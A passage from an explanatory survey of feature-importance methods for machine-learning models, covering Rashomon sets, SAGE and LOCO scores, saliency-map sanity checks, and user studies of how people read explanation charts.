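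Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study COMPAS, a commercial model that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They could not inspect the model, so they considered a flexible class of models that predicted its scores from criminal records. They calculated how much any accurate model in the class could rely on race and sex, and concluded that these features and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS's scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate models relied on race and sex as much as COMPAS did.

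They describe computing the full range for neural networks as an open problem, because even finding the network with the lowest training loss is unsolved. Training several networks from different starting weights shows only part of this range, since other good networks may have more extreme scores.

### The Rashomon importance distribution

The set of good models also changes with the data. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) therefore recommends considering both all the good models for a dataset and reasonable changes to the data. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023), in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, do this in four steps:

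1. Create many datasets by drawing cases from the original with replacement.
2. Find all the nearly optimal models for each dataset.
3. Calculate the importance of a feature in every one of these models.
4. Combine the results into one distribution, giving each dataset equal weight.

The fourth step prevents a dataset with thousands of good models from outweighing one with ten. When Donnelly and colleagues resampled a simulated dataset of 124 cases 500 times, the number of good models per resampled dataset ranged from ten to more than 10,000. In one resampled dataset, a feature's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33 across the good models, so some of them did not need it. In another, it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which makes the feature seem essential.

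On four simulated problems, the new method separated all relevant features from irrelevant ones. Its ranges contained the true models' importance scores in 95% of tests on new data. Four competing methods separated the features equally well, but each almost always missed the true score of at least one feature.

Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict high levels of HIV in infected cells. The most important was LINC00486, which had a positive score in 78.4% of good models, averaged over the resampled datasets. They found no earlier research linking it to HIV. The percentage measures agreement among good models, not the probability that the gene affects the virus.

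The method requires a complete list of the good models, which in 2023 could be made only for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models. Paillard and colleagues criticise it for averaging the scores of individual models, because this does not reduce the models' excess risk. But an ensemble is meant to give one accurate estimate, while a Rashomon distribution is meant to show how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

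### Confidence intervals for conditional SAGE

Burk and colleagues do not offer SAGE's own error estimates as confidence intervals, because nobody had established how often the resulting ranges contain the true value. In September 2026, Gnasso proposed confidence intervals for conditional SAGE that combine cross-fitting with his correction for the finite number of sampled outputs.

In simulations with 500 cases and independent features, Gnasso's 95% intervals contained the true scores 91% to 96% of the time. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, that rate fell to 73% for one and 68% for the other. More data did not solve the problem, because the standard error remained too small. He recommends scoring such features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling.

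The intervals also depend on a good method of filling in missing features. When Gnasso used a method that assumed the wrong kind of dependence between two features, coverage for that pair fell to 80% and 88%.

His theory requires the errors of both the model and the method of filling in features to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, so Paillard and colleagues' objection applies here too. The main simulations used a known formula as the model and did not test the effect of imperfect training. Because his scores describe the model's output, an interval can be accurate for his target even if the model predicts badly.

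### Recovering known scores

Researchers can measure the total error in simulations where they know the true scores. In November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen published such a study of two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2. These pretrained networks take labelled examples as part of their input and make predictions for a new table without further training. The study compared them with three kinds of boosted trees and a regularised linear regression.

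The researchers created 48 scenarios by combining 200 or 1,000 training cases, 10 or 50 features, three levels of correlation and four kinds of target. They ran each scenario 50 times and compared the estimated scores with exact ones. Some of their average results are below. The share of relevant features found is calculated as if the analyst knew how many there were and selected that many from the top of the ranking.

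| Score, target and measure of recovery | TabPFN-3 | TabICLv2 | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature used alone, nonlinear target: share of relevant features found | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.774–0.845 |
| LOCO, interactions only: error in relative scores (lower is better) | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.044–0.058 |
| Conditional SAGE, nonlinear target: rank correlation with the true scores | 0.803 | 0.812 | 0.788–0.816 |

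When each feature was scored by using it alone, the foundation models did best. Their advantage may be exaggerated, because the boosted trees kept settings chosen for the full set of features and could overfit when trained on only one. For SAGE, which the researchers tested only with ten features, the methods were about equally accurate.

Models that predicted more accurately often gave more accurate scores, as the excess-risk analysis would suggest, but not always. On targets made only of interactions, the foundation models' excess risk averaged 22% and 27% of the target's variance, compared with 40% to 55% for the boosted trees. But with 1,000 cases, 50 features and a correlation of 0.9, LOCO found about 67% and 57% of the relevant features with the foundation models and 75% with the boosted trees.

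### Whether a ranking is stable

Many analysts report only the order of the features. To test whether that order is stable, they can rank the features on several parts of the data and compare the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Paillard and colleagues did this on their three simulated problems and found that LOCO and SAGE rankings agreed more closely when they scored an ensemble as a whole than when they averaged its members' scores.

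Feature rankings can agree more across cross-validation folds than they would on new data, because the training sets overlap. In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three quarters of their cases. A stable ranking can also be wrong, since networks with the same bias may consistently rank the same feature too low.

A ranking can be unstable even when the method is sound. X1 and X2 both have a conditional SAGE value of 2, so which one comes first in an estimated ranking is random, however large the sample. To check whether two LOCO scores really differ, an analyst can compare the two reduced networks on the same test cases. The full network's loss appears in both scores and cancels, so the difference between the scores is the difference between the reduced networks' losses.

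The ranking of features can be more stable than their scores. Williamson and colleagues ranked groups of features by how well they predicted whether an antibody would neutralise each of 611 HIV variants. The top groups were similar whether the researchers measured accuracy or AUC, but the scores and their p-values differed greatly.

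## What a single score leaves out

Suppose a network predicts hospital readmission correctly for 65 of 100 patients, but for only 60 when an analyst retrains it without a certain blood test. The test's score is 5 percentage points. The blood test may have corrected five predictions and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 30 and spoiled 25, changing the prediction for 55 of the 100 patients. The score is less certain in the second case, with a standard error of about 7 points instead of 2.

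Counting the corrected and spoiled predictions separates these cases, and splitting the counts by group can explain them:

| Patients | Number | Corrected | Spoiled | Right without the test | Right with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 40 | 28 | 2 | 10 | 36 |
| 65 and over | 60 | 2 | 23 | 50 | 29 |
| All | 100 | 30 | 25 | 60 | 65 |

If the hospital used the test only for patients under 65, it would get 36 + 50 = 86 predictions right. The analyst should confirm this on new patients, because searching through many groups will turn up some large differences by chance.

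### The direction and shape of an effect

A contribution score doesn't depend on whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If both the target and model A in the running example contained −2·X1 instead of 2·X1, every score would stay the same.

A partial dependence plot shows the direction and shape of a feature's effect, which a single score omits. The analyst gives every test case the same value of the feature, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the network's predictions. Repeating this for a range of values produces a curve. For X1 in model A, the curve is a straight line with a slope of 2. For a model that outputs the square of a feature, the curve is U-shaped.

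*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) points out that a partial dependence curve, which averages a model's predictions over all cases, can hide effects that differ between cases. Suppose a model's output rises with a drug's dose for half of the patients and falls equally fast for the other half. The average curve is flat, which suggests that the dose doesn't matter. Goldstein and colleagues instead draw one curve per case, called an individual conditional expectation curve. In this example, half of the curves would slope up and half would slope down. Drawing them requires no extra computation, because the analyst has already made the predictions to calculate the average.

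Both plots share shuffling's weakness of running the network on rows that may be impossible. The slope for X1 is 2 in model A but 1 in model B, although the two models make the same predictions on all real cases. The plots also don't use the correct answers, so the overreacting model that predicts 2·W has a steep curve even though W adds nothing to its accuracy.

### Importance curves

To show where a feature affects performance, Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, plot the change in loss instead of the prediction. For case i and a replacement value x of feature j, the change is

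$$\Delta L_i(x) = \ell\bigl(f(x, x_{-j}^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\bigr) - \ell\bigl(f(x^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\bigr)$$

Plotting this for one case over many values of x gives an individual conditional importance curve. Averaging these curves over all cases gives the partial importance curve, and averaging that curve over the feature's observed values gives the permutation score.

The partial importance curve for X1 in model A is 4 + 4x². Setting X1 to its mean of 0 in every case raises the squared error by 4, and setting it to 2 raises the error by 20. The average of the curve is 4 + 4 = 8, which is the permutation score from the running example.

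Casalicchio and colleagues applied the method to a random forest trained on the Boston Housing data. LSTAT, the percentage of residents with low social status, was the most important feature, with a score of 32.0. Its curve was highest for values below 10, which they took as a sign that LSTAT matters more there. But when they kept only the areas with LSTAT below 10, its score fell to 10.4.

The two results are compatible because the horizontal axis shows the replacement value, not the area's true value. A low LSTAT value causes large errors when the analyst assigns it to a poor area. Once the poor areas are removed, all the replacement values are similar to the true ones and cause smaller errors. The curve therefore shows which replacement values increase the error most. To find out which areas benefit from the feature, an analyst has to group the individual curves by the areas' true values.

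The individual curves also show where the feature makes predictions worse. For 18 of the 166 test areas, the forest would have predicted better on average with a random LSTAT value than with the correct one. Leaving out these areas raised the score from 32.0 to 35.3. These areas are useful for finding faults in the model, but removing them from a reported score would exaggerate the feature's contribution.

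### Who benefits from a feature

The two leading features also switched ranks when the Boston data was restricted to areas with LSTAT below 10. Over all areas, the number of rooms scored 15.6, about half as much as LSTAT. In the restricted data, it scored 29.6, almost three times as much as LSTAT.

Casalicchio and colleagues show a more extreme reversal in a simulation. One feature has a weight of 11 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, and a second feature has these weights swapped. The two features had almost equal scores overall in a random forest, about 77 each. The scores were about 152 and 1 in one half of the cases, and about 1 and 151 in the other.

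An analyst can make such a breakdown only after choosing the groups. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, look for the groups automatically with a method called global attribution mapping:

1. Compute a local attribution for every case.
2. Drop the signs and rescale each attribution so that its scores add up to 1.
3. Measure how differently each pair of attributions ranks the features, giving more weight to features with high scores.
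4. Cluster the attributions, and describe each cluster by its most central member and its size.

In a test on artificial data, only feature A was informative for 75% of the cases and only feature B for the rest. The method found one group with 72% of the cases, in which A had a weight of 0.94, and another with 28%, in which B had a weight of 0.87. A single global score would have made it look as if every prediction relied on both features. For a network that recognises poisonous mushrooms, the method found three groups. Spore colour was the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms, and odour was the most important for the others.

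The clustering treats two attributions as identical if they rank the features in the same order, even if one divides the credit 51 to 49 and the other 99 to 1. The method also explains predictions, not accuracy. In the hospital example, the blood test strongly affects the predictions for both age groups, so it could get a high weight in both, even though it improves accuracy for one group and reduces it for the other. To find that difference, an analyst would have to cluster the changes in loss and keep their signs.

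### Which features work together

A feature can have a LOCO score of zero because it is useless or because another feature duplicates it. König and colleagues separate these cases by splitting each feature's LOCO score into three parts, drawn as bars. The first is the variance that the feature explains alone. The second, interaction, is how much more variance an unrestricted model explains than a model limited to the sum of a function of this feature and a function of all the others. The third is the remainder, the effect of dependence, which is usually negative.

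| Feature | Alone | Interaction | Dependence | LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1, which has an exact copy | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| A feature unrelated to the target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One of two coin flips, target −1 or 1 depending on whether they differ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

König and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts house prices from longitude, latitude and distance from the ocean. Longitude and latitude each predict little alone, but together they give the exact location, so most of their contribution is interaction. Distance from the ocean is informative alone, but the model can compute it from the two coordinates.

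These bars compare one feature with all the others together, so they don't show which of the others affect its score. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) shows this with a coloured grid. Each cell gives the amount by which one feature's LOCO score falls or rises when another feature joins the model. In the running example, the score of X1 would fall from 4 to 0 when X2 joins. In the coin example, the score of either flip would rise from 0 to 1 when the other joins. The grid divides the score differently from the bars because it counts some effects of dependence as cooperation.

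### Where in the input the evidence lies

When a network classifies a handwritten digit as a 3, a heatmap can mark the strokes that led to the decision. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows such maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the network's output score back through the layers, dividing it at each step among the neurons that contributed, until every pixel has a share of the score. In the maps, red pixels count towards a class and blue ones count against it.

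If the analyst asks for the evidence that the 3 is a 9, the map turns blue at the upper left, where a 9 would have a stroke that closes the loop. The map shows where the evidence is and whether it counts for or against the label, even when the evidence comes from an empty part of the image. A heatmap also doesn't require anyone to name the features in advance, so it might highlight a mark in the corner of an X-ray that nobody had thought to record or remove.

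Samek and colleagues distinguish explanations of individual predictions from the features typical of a class. Wheels and handlebars may be the best evidence for a bicycle in most photographs. If a parked car hides them in one photograph, the network may recognise the bicycle by its rider, and a list of typical features would give the wrong explanation.

### The case for numbers

A heatmap shows one input, and the viewer has to decide what the map means. If it highlights a cat's ears, the viewer may conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a striking picture can make people feel strongly that they understand the network, whether or not the picture is faithful to it. They compare visual inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own ideas in inkblots. Researchers may also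 choose the examples that best support their argument, and nobody can inspect enough pictures to cover every model and dataset.

A number makes the claim about cats testable. Someone could predict that hiding the ears would lower accuracy on cat photographs by at least 10 percentage points, and a fall of 2 points would refute the prediction. Other researchers could repeat the measurement on another network and compare the results. Leavitt and Morcos consider pictures and intuition essential for forming hypotheses, but they object to stopping there.

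### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the network

The best-known evidence for this warning is in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A heatmap that explains what the network has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced.

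Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, however, produced almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks outlines without using a network or training data. Such maps look convincing because outlines usually coincide with the object.

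After the researchers had randomised many layers, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird in the map of integrated gradients scores, but the signs of the pixel scores had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores was close to zero. A display that drops the signs would hide this change.

In another test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as evidence for the predicted class.

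Later studies dispute how much these tests prove. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images partly explains the results. An MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so any reasonable map will highlight the digit, whether the network is trained or random. They joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the object from one set of classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one.

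Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to using the test to rank methods in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. A map of pure noise gets one of the best possible scores, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Partial randomisation also leaves some of the original network intact. Many networks have connections that carry signals around a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer may barely affect the output, and a faithful map should then barely change either.

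This second argument doesn't explain why guided backpropagation gave similar maps when all the weights were random, but Yona and Greenfeld's argument could. Neither reply defends using a map that doesn't depend on the network. Binder and colleagues accept using the test to detect whether randomisation has any effect, but not to choose between methods that pass.

Researchers still use the test in this limited role. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) includes it as one of several diagnostics and cites its shortcomings. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) proposes heatmaps that can look like the output of an edge detector, so it compares maps from a trained network and a fully random one on 100 photographs. The regions selected by the two sets of maps overlapped by only 4.2% on average, measured as shared area divided by combined area. The maps therefore depend on the trained weights, although this doesn't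 prove that they mark the right pixels. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds the reverse check, which keeps the network and shuffles the image's pixels.

### Grading heatmaps with numbers

Samek and colleagues had already proposed a numerical test of whether a heatmap marks the right pixels:

1. Divide the image into small regions and rank them by their heatmap scores.
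2. Replace the highest-ranked region with random colours and record the network's score for its original prediction.
3. Continue down the ranking, keeping the earlier replacements.
4. Average the fall in the network's score over all steps and all images.

With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after k replacements, L for the number of steps and angle brackets for the average over images, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

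$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \bigl( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \bigr) \right\rangle$$

Suppose the network's score starts at 0.9, falls to 0.5 after one region is replaced, and falls to 0.2 after a second. The AOPC is (0 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3, or about 0.37. Replacing the same two regions in the opposite order might give scores of 0.8 and then 0.2, which lowers the AOPC to about 0.27. The AOPC is therefore higher for heatmaps that rank the most important regions first.

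Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images from each of three collections and replaced 100 regions of 9 by 9 pixels in each image, about 16% of its area. LRP, which some of the same researchers had developed, had the highest AOPC on all three collections. Deconvolution, an older method of projecting the network's signals back onto the image, came second. Heatmaps based on gradients scored lower than a random order on one collection, whose images differed from those the network had been trained on.

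The test replaces the viewer's impression with a measurement that relies on its own assumptions. Patches of random colour are unfamiliar to the network, so its score may fall partly for reasons other than lost information. This problem led to ROAR. The AOPC also uses the class the network predicted instead of the correct one, so it evaluates an explanation of the network's output, not its accuracy.

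Numerical tests can also contradict each other. When Binder and colleagues replaced image regions with blurred copies, guided backpropagation identified the influential regions better than plain gradients, but it does much worse than them in the weight-randomisation test. The blurring test measures the response to a changed image, while the weight-randomisation test measures the response to a changed network, so a good result in one can't replace a good result in the other.

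### Drawing the scores as a map

An analyst can draw scores as a picture, so the two are not really alternatives. Covert and colleagues computed a SAGE value for each pixel position in MNIST and coloured it blue if the pixel improved the network's performance and red if it made it worse. The most important pixels were in the centre, where the digits appear. In the corresponding map of permutation scores, the centre was noisy and included many negative values.

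The SAGE map describes the whole dataset, though it looks like a heatmap. A pixel that helps the network recognise a 3 but misleads it about an 8 may have a value near zero and almost disappear from the map. A SAGE value averages the pixel's contributions to the loss on single images, so an analyst could draw a separate map for each image, or one for all the 3s and another for all the 8s. Similarly, importance curves for single cases average to one curve, which then averages to one score.

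How much to average matters more than whether to show the results as numbers or as an image. An average over the data supports general claims about a network and is less sensitive to unusual cases. Results for individual cases show where the average fails, but each is weak evidence about other cases. A numerical attribution for one patient is no more general than a heatmap for that patient, and a map of SAGE values leaves out as much about single images as a table of them.

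### What to report with the scores

Researchers can report much of what a score leaves out in the accompanying text. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use local feature attributions, which divide a single prediction among features. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Readers need to know which method and settings produced each explanation to interpret such a disagreement.

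Most of the items have a natural counterpart for contribution scores, given in the right-hand column:

| Item in the checklist | Counterpart for a contribution score |
|---|---|
| Model and explained output | Model, performance measure, test population and total performance |
| Definition and display of features | Exact columns, regions or words in each feature, and any rescaling or dropped signs |
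| Baseline or reference | Constant prediction or smaller model used for comparison |
| Meaning of a missing feature | Method of removal, with or without retraining |
| Path or sampling strategy | Rule for dividing credit among features |
| Axioms that hold | Whether the scores add up to the total, and what a zero means |
| Approximation and randomness | Number of shuffles, orders or training runs, with standard errors |
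| Sanity check | Score of a feature known to be irrelevant, such as random numbers |
| Faithfulness or stability | Agreement with retraining and between equally accurate networks |
| Known failure modes | Related features, impossible rows and clues left by the removal |

The checklist doesn't cover who benefits from a feature, because a local attribution concerns one case. A report of contribution scores should include this information. For the blood test, it could list, beside the score, how many predictions the test corrected and how many it spoiled. It could also note that accuracy rose from 25% to 90% among patients under 65 but fell from 83% to 48% among older patients.

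## How people read numerical and graphical explanations

Most user studies of explanations test how people read the explanation of a single prediction, such as why a model refused someone a loan. These studies apply only indirectly to contribution scores, because the scores describe accuracy over many cases. But both kinds of explanation often use the same bar charts and tables, so readers may make similar mistakes.

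Researchers test whether readers, such as hospital managers, understand a chart of contribution scores, prefer it to a table, trust the network more after seeing it, and make better decisions with it. They measure these outcomes separately because a display can improve one and worsen another.

### Reading more into a chart than it contains

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of explanation, including a bar chart of global scores, on 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The chart ranked medical measurements, such as glucose and body mass index, by their importance to a model that estimated the risk of a disease. The scores came from the model's coefficients or from how a decision tree split its training data, so they did not measure accuracy on new cases.

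Participants judged two statements about the chart as true, false or impossible to infer. The first concerned something the chart showed, such as which measurement was most important, and 68% judged it correctly. The second claimed, for example, that raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The bars showed how important each feature was but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk, so the right answer was "impossible to infer". The coefficients of the researchers' regression imply that only about 20% chose it, fewer than the one-third expected from guessing.

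People who inferred a direction were more confident than those who recognised that the chart did not show one. Many of them probably relied on already knowing that excess weight raises the risk of diabetes. Their answer may describe the model correctly, but the chart then seems to confirm a belief for which it provides no evidence. Similarly, a manager who sees a high contribution score for a blood test may assume that a high test result means a high risk.

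Few user studies have tested global scores. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, lists only two that used permutation importance. Studies that compare global with local explanations suggest that global ones can make people feel they understand more than they do. In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) had people predict whether a defendant would reoffend and which type of forest covered an area. According to *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023), Wang and Yin found that local explanations improved people's answers to questions about the model, while global ones made people think they understood it better.

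Preference can be just as misleading, since many participants in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (2023) preferred longer, global explanations that they did not fully understand. Combining global explanations with explanations of individual predictions may help. *Best of both worlds* (2021) tested 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners with an image classifier. Those who saw which concepts mattered both overall and in each image were significantly better at predicting the classifier's output than those who saw only the overall explanation.

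### Six displays of one loan model

*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of explaining a model that recommended whether to give someone a loan. Of the project's 818 participants, who were mostly non-experts, 438 took part in this comparison and the other 380 took part in follow-up experiments.

Each participant saw one type of display for seven loan decisions. After each decision, they answered questions about what the model would decide, which feature mattered most and which features pushed towards "yes" or "no". They also rated their trust in the model and answered questions about whether it was biased. The model used age, education, occupation, working hours and sex, and it favoured men.

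| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME: bars for each feature, with a table of values | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall: bars that lead step by step to the prediction | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot: opposing contributions along one line | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5: coloured table of numbers | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Effect curves: the prediction as one feature changes | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
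| Anchors: if-then rules | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

The researchers gave the displays the same feature order and contribution values, so the comparison tests the designs rather than the methods they are named after. The table of numbers did nearly as well as the bars, which also had numbers printed on or beside them. Displays that stated the size and direction of each contribution had a much higher average comprehension score (38.97) than those that left people to work them out (23.46).

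The questions favored the explicit displays because they asked for exactly the information those displays stated. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that effect curves are not designed to show importance. But a curve shows how the prediction would change if the applicant were older, which a bar of SHAP values cannot show. A test about such changes might have reversed the ranking.

### Why better understanding lowered trust

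Participants who understood the loan model better tended to trust it less, but the correlation was weak (−0.28), with comprehension accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. Kaufman and colleagues attribute the correlation to the model's bias, because people who understood the model were more likely to notice that it treated men and women differently, and those who noticed trusted it less. Comprehension had no significant effect on trust once the analysis included perceived bias.

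The follow-up experiments changed one thing at a time. In the first, some participants could see each feature's exact contribution by moving the mouse over the effect curves. Their comprehension was 0.68 standard deviations higher than that of people who saw the ordinary curves, and their trust was 0.26 standard deviations lower. The second experiment kept a clear display but replaced the model with a fairer one, which raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations. Better understanding can therefore help people trust a model less when it deserves less trust, but it does not have to reduce trust.

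The third experiment changed the display of the same biased model. Adding effect curves to a simpler design made people perceive less bias and raised their trust by 0.20 standard deviations, but barely changed their comprehension. The added trust was undeserved because the model was no fairer than before.

Trust also depended on things unrelated to the quality of the model. People trusted it much more when they thought it would give them a loan. Some considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. *How do I fool you?* (2019) found a similar reaction among 41 domain experts who saw different explanations of one model that used race and gender. Experts were more willing to trust the model when the explanation left out those two features, despite a warning that the explanations were not causal, and this accounted for most of the difference in trust.

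### Bar charts, waterfall plots and force plots

A waterfall plot contains more information than a bar chart because it shows how the contributions add up to the prediction. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps readers. They recruited 267 people online for one experiment and 279 for another, and showed them explanations of predicted house prices. Each person saw two of three displays (a bar chart, a waterfall plot and a force plot) and answered nine questions about each.

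Participants answered questions about which features were important, whether each raised or lowered the price, and what several features contributed together. On the first display they saw, participants did no better with waterfall plots than with bars, even on the questions about adding contributions. They did slightly better with waterfall plots on some questions when those plots came second, which suggests that they had learned from the first display.

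In the first experiment, the odds of answering the basic questions correctly were about half as high with a force plot as with a bar chart, and people also found force plots less informative. The disadvantage largely disappeared when people saw the force plot second. In the second experiment, the researchers moved the positive contributions to the right, where readers expect them. The force plot then no longer seemed much worse, though the statistical evidence for that improvement was weak. Collaris and colleagues recommend avoiding force plots, but their two experiments give stronger support for choosing simple bars than for a general rule against force plots.

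Participants who knew more about AI found the displays more informative but answered slightly fewer questions correctly. This result does not support the idea that experts need a more complicated chart.

One of the most common mistakes also appeared in the study of global scores. When Collaris and colleagues asked what would happen to the predicted price of a house if a feature increased, 91% of people answered that it would rise or fall. SHAP values do not show this. The local crime rate may have lowered a house's predicted price compared with the average prediction, but that does not determine what a further increase in crime would do. The researchers suspect that people answered from common sense about house prices.

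### Charts and text about cancer risk

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared charts with written explanations of QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw a chart of SHAP values. Half also saw a chart made with a simpler method, which changes one feature to a healthy baseline value and records how much the predicted risk changes. The other half also saw the simpler method's results, but as text, with sentences such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%".

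The text contained the same percentages as the simpler chart, so the study did not compare words with numbers. Members of the public rated their own understanding at 6.55 out of 10 for the text, 5.49 for the simpler chart and 5.62 for the SHAP chart. Medical students rated theirs at 6.73 for the text, 6.81 for the simpler chart and 6.18 for the SHAP chart. The results for trust were less consistent. The public trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, while the medical students trusted the simpler chart more.

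People could usually find the most important feature. Among the public, 72% named it correctly for at least three of four patients, as did 86% of the medical students. But when the researchers offered four definitions of the percentages, most people chose a wrong one. The medical students identified the simpler method's definition about 39% of the time. The other results, between about 24% and 32%, were not reliably better than the 25% expected from guessing.

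One of the wrong definitions described the percentage as the feature's portion of the predicted risk. In the researchers' example, the patient's total risk was 31.9%, but the six listed changes added up to about 108 percentage points, so they could not be portions of that risk. The sum is so large because the simpler method, like LOCO, counts the joint effect of interacting features more than once. A reader can rank such scores correctly and still misunderstand what they measure.

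### Faith in numbers nobody can read

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, examined how people interpret unlabeled numbers. They recruited 96 students from a university AI course and 83 online workers with no training in AI or programming. Participants imagined they were stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots trying to bring them food across a field of boulders and a river of lava.

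All three robots made the same moves. One explained its reasons in words, another announced each action without giving a reason, and the third displayed only a list of numbers. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how much future reward each possible action would bring. They were not contribution scores, and the display did not show what the numbers meant or which action each belonged to. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how easy their explanations were to understand, and gave reasons for their rankings.

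Ehsan and colleagues found "unwarranted faith in numbers" in both groups. Many AI students took the numbers as evidence of an algorithm and believed they could use them to find faults in the robot, even when they could not interpret them. Only a few worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest value. Even if the Q-values had been labeled, the students could not have learned from them why one action had a higher value than another. Some people without AI training saw the numbers as intelligent because they could not understand them. They associated numbers with precision and words with uncertainty.

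This faith had limits, since both groups generally gave the top rank to the robot that gave reasons and usually ranked the numerical robot last. The AI students found the numerical robot harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but considered it more intelligent. They had about equal confidence in the two robots' ability to do the task. The people without AI training had more confidence in the robot that announced its actions, though they did not consider it more intelligent.

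The AI students were more likely than the online workers to rank the numerical robot highly, but training may not be the only reason. The groups had similar ages and levels of education, but students and online workers may differ in other ways. The students had also just taken exams on the type of learning the robots used, so they may have had unusually good reasons to expect the numbers to be useful.

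### When numbers raise trust and when they lower it

Explicit numbers made people trust the loan model less, but unlabelled numbers made some people think more highly of a robot. This is most likely because people could understand the loan model's numbers but not the robot's. They could see from a labelled contribution that an applicant's sex had counted against her, but they could learn nothing from an unlabelled Q-value, so they judged the robot by how technical its output looked.

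The studies also measured different attitudes. Kaufman and colleagues asked about trust in a model's decisions, while Ehsan and colleagues asked about intelligence and confidence. Neither study compared the same numbers with and without labels. A direct test would show people labelled and unlabelled scores for a good model and a bad one, then check whether the labels helped them trust the good one more.

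If this explanation is right, the unit of a contribution score matters as much as its format. "Blood test: 5.0" could mean five percentage points of accuracy, a rise in squared error or a share of the total. The manager can more easily understand and question the statement "With the blood test, the network is right for five more patients in every 100." But the cancer study suggests that a written definition is not always enough, because its participants had read one beside each explanation.

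### Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can be clear and popular without improving people's decisions. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment on matching conference papers with suitable reviewers. Most participants who saw text highlighted by popular explanation methods found the highlights helpful, and the explanations made them more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse.

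People may accept a wrong prediction because it comes with an explanation. In *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (2024), participants were fairly confident in correct predictions with or without an explanation. When the model was wrong, their confidence tended to rise as it gave more explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) report that explanations have not consistently improved decisions across studies, and that some studies suggest they increase reliance on wrong predictions.

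Papantonis and Belle measured decisions and understanding in the same experiment. They asked 112 people to guess whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, then showed them a model's prediction and let them change their answer. One group saw only the prediction. A second also saw how confident the model was, and a third also saw figures on its past accuracy for each answer. The fourth saw all of this plus local and global SHAP charts. The model was right on 75% of the test cases.

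The three groups that saw the model's confidence were significantly more accurate than the model, while the group that saw only its predictions was not. Seeing the model's confidence was therefore enough to improve decisions, and adding charts brought no clear further gain. The charts did improve people's understanding of the model, both in their own opinion and on a nine-question test. But when both they and the model were confident, people who had the charts became slightly less accurate after seeing the model's advice, perhaps because they relied on it too much. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the local and global charts, since the same group saw both.

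### Displaying uncertainty

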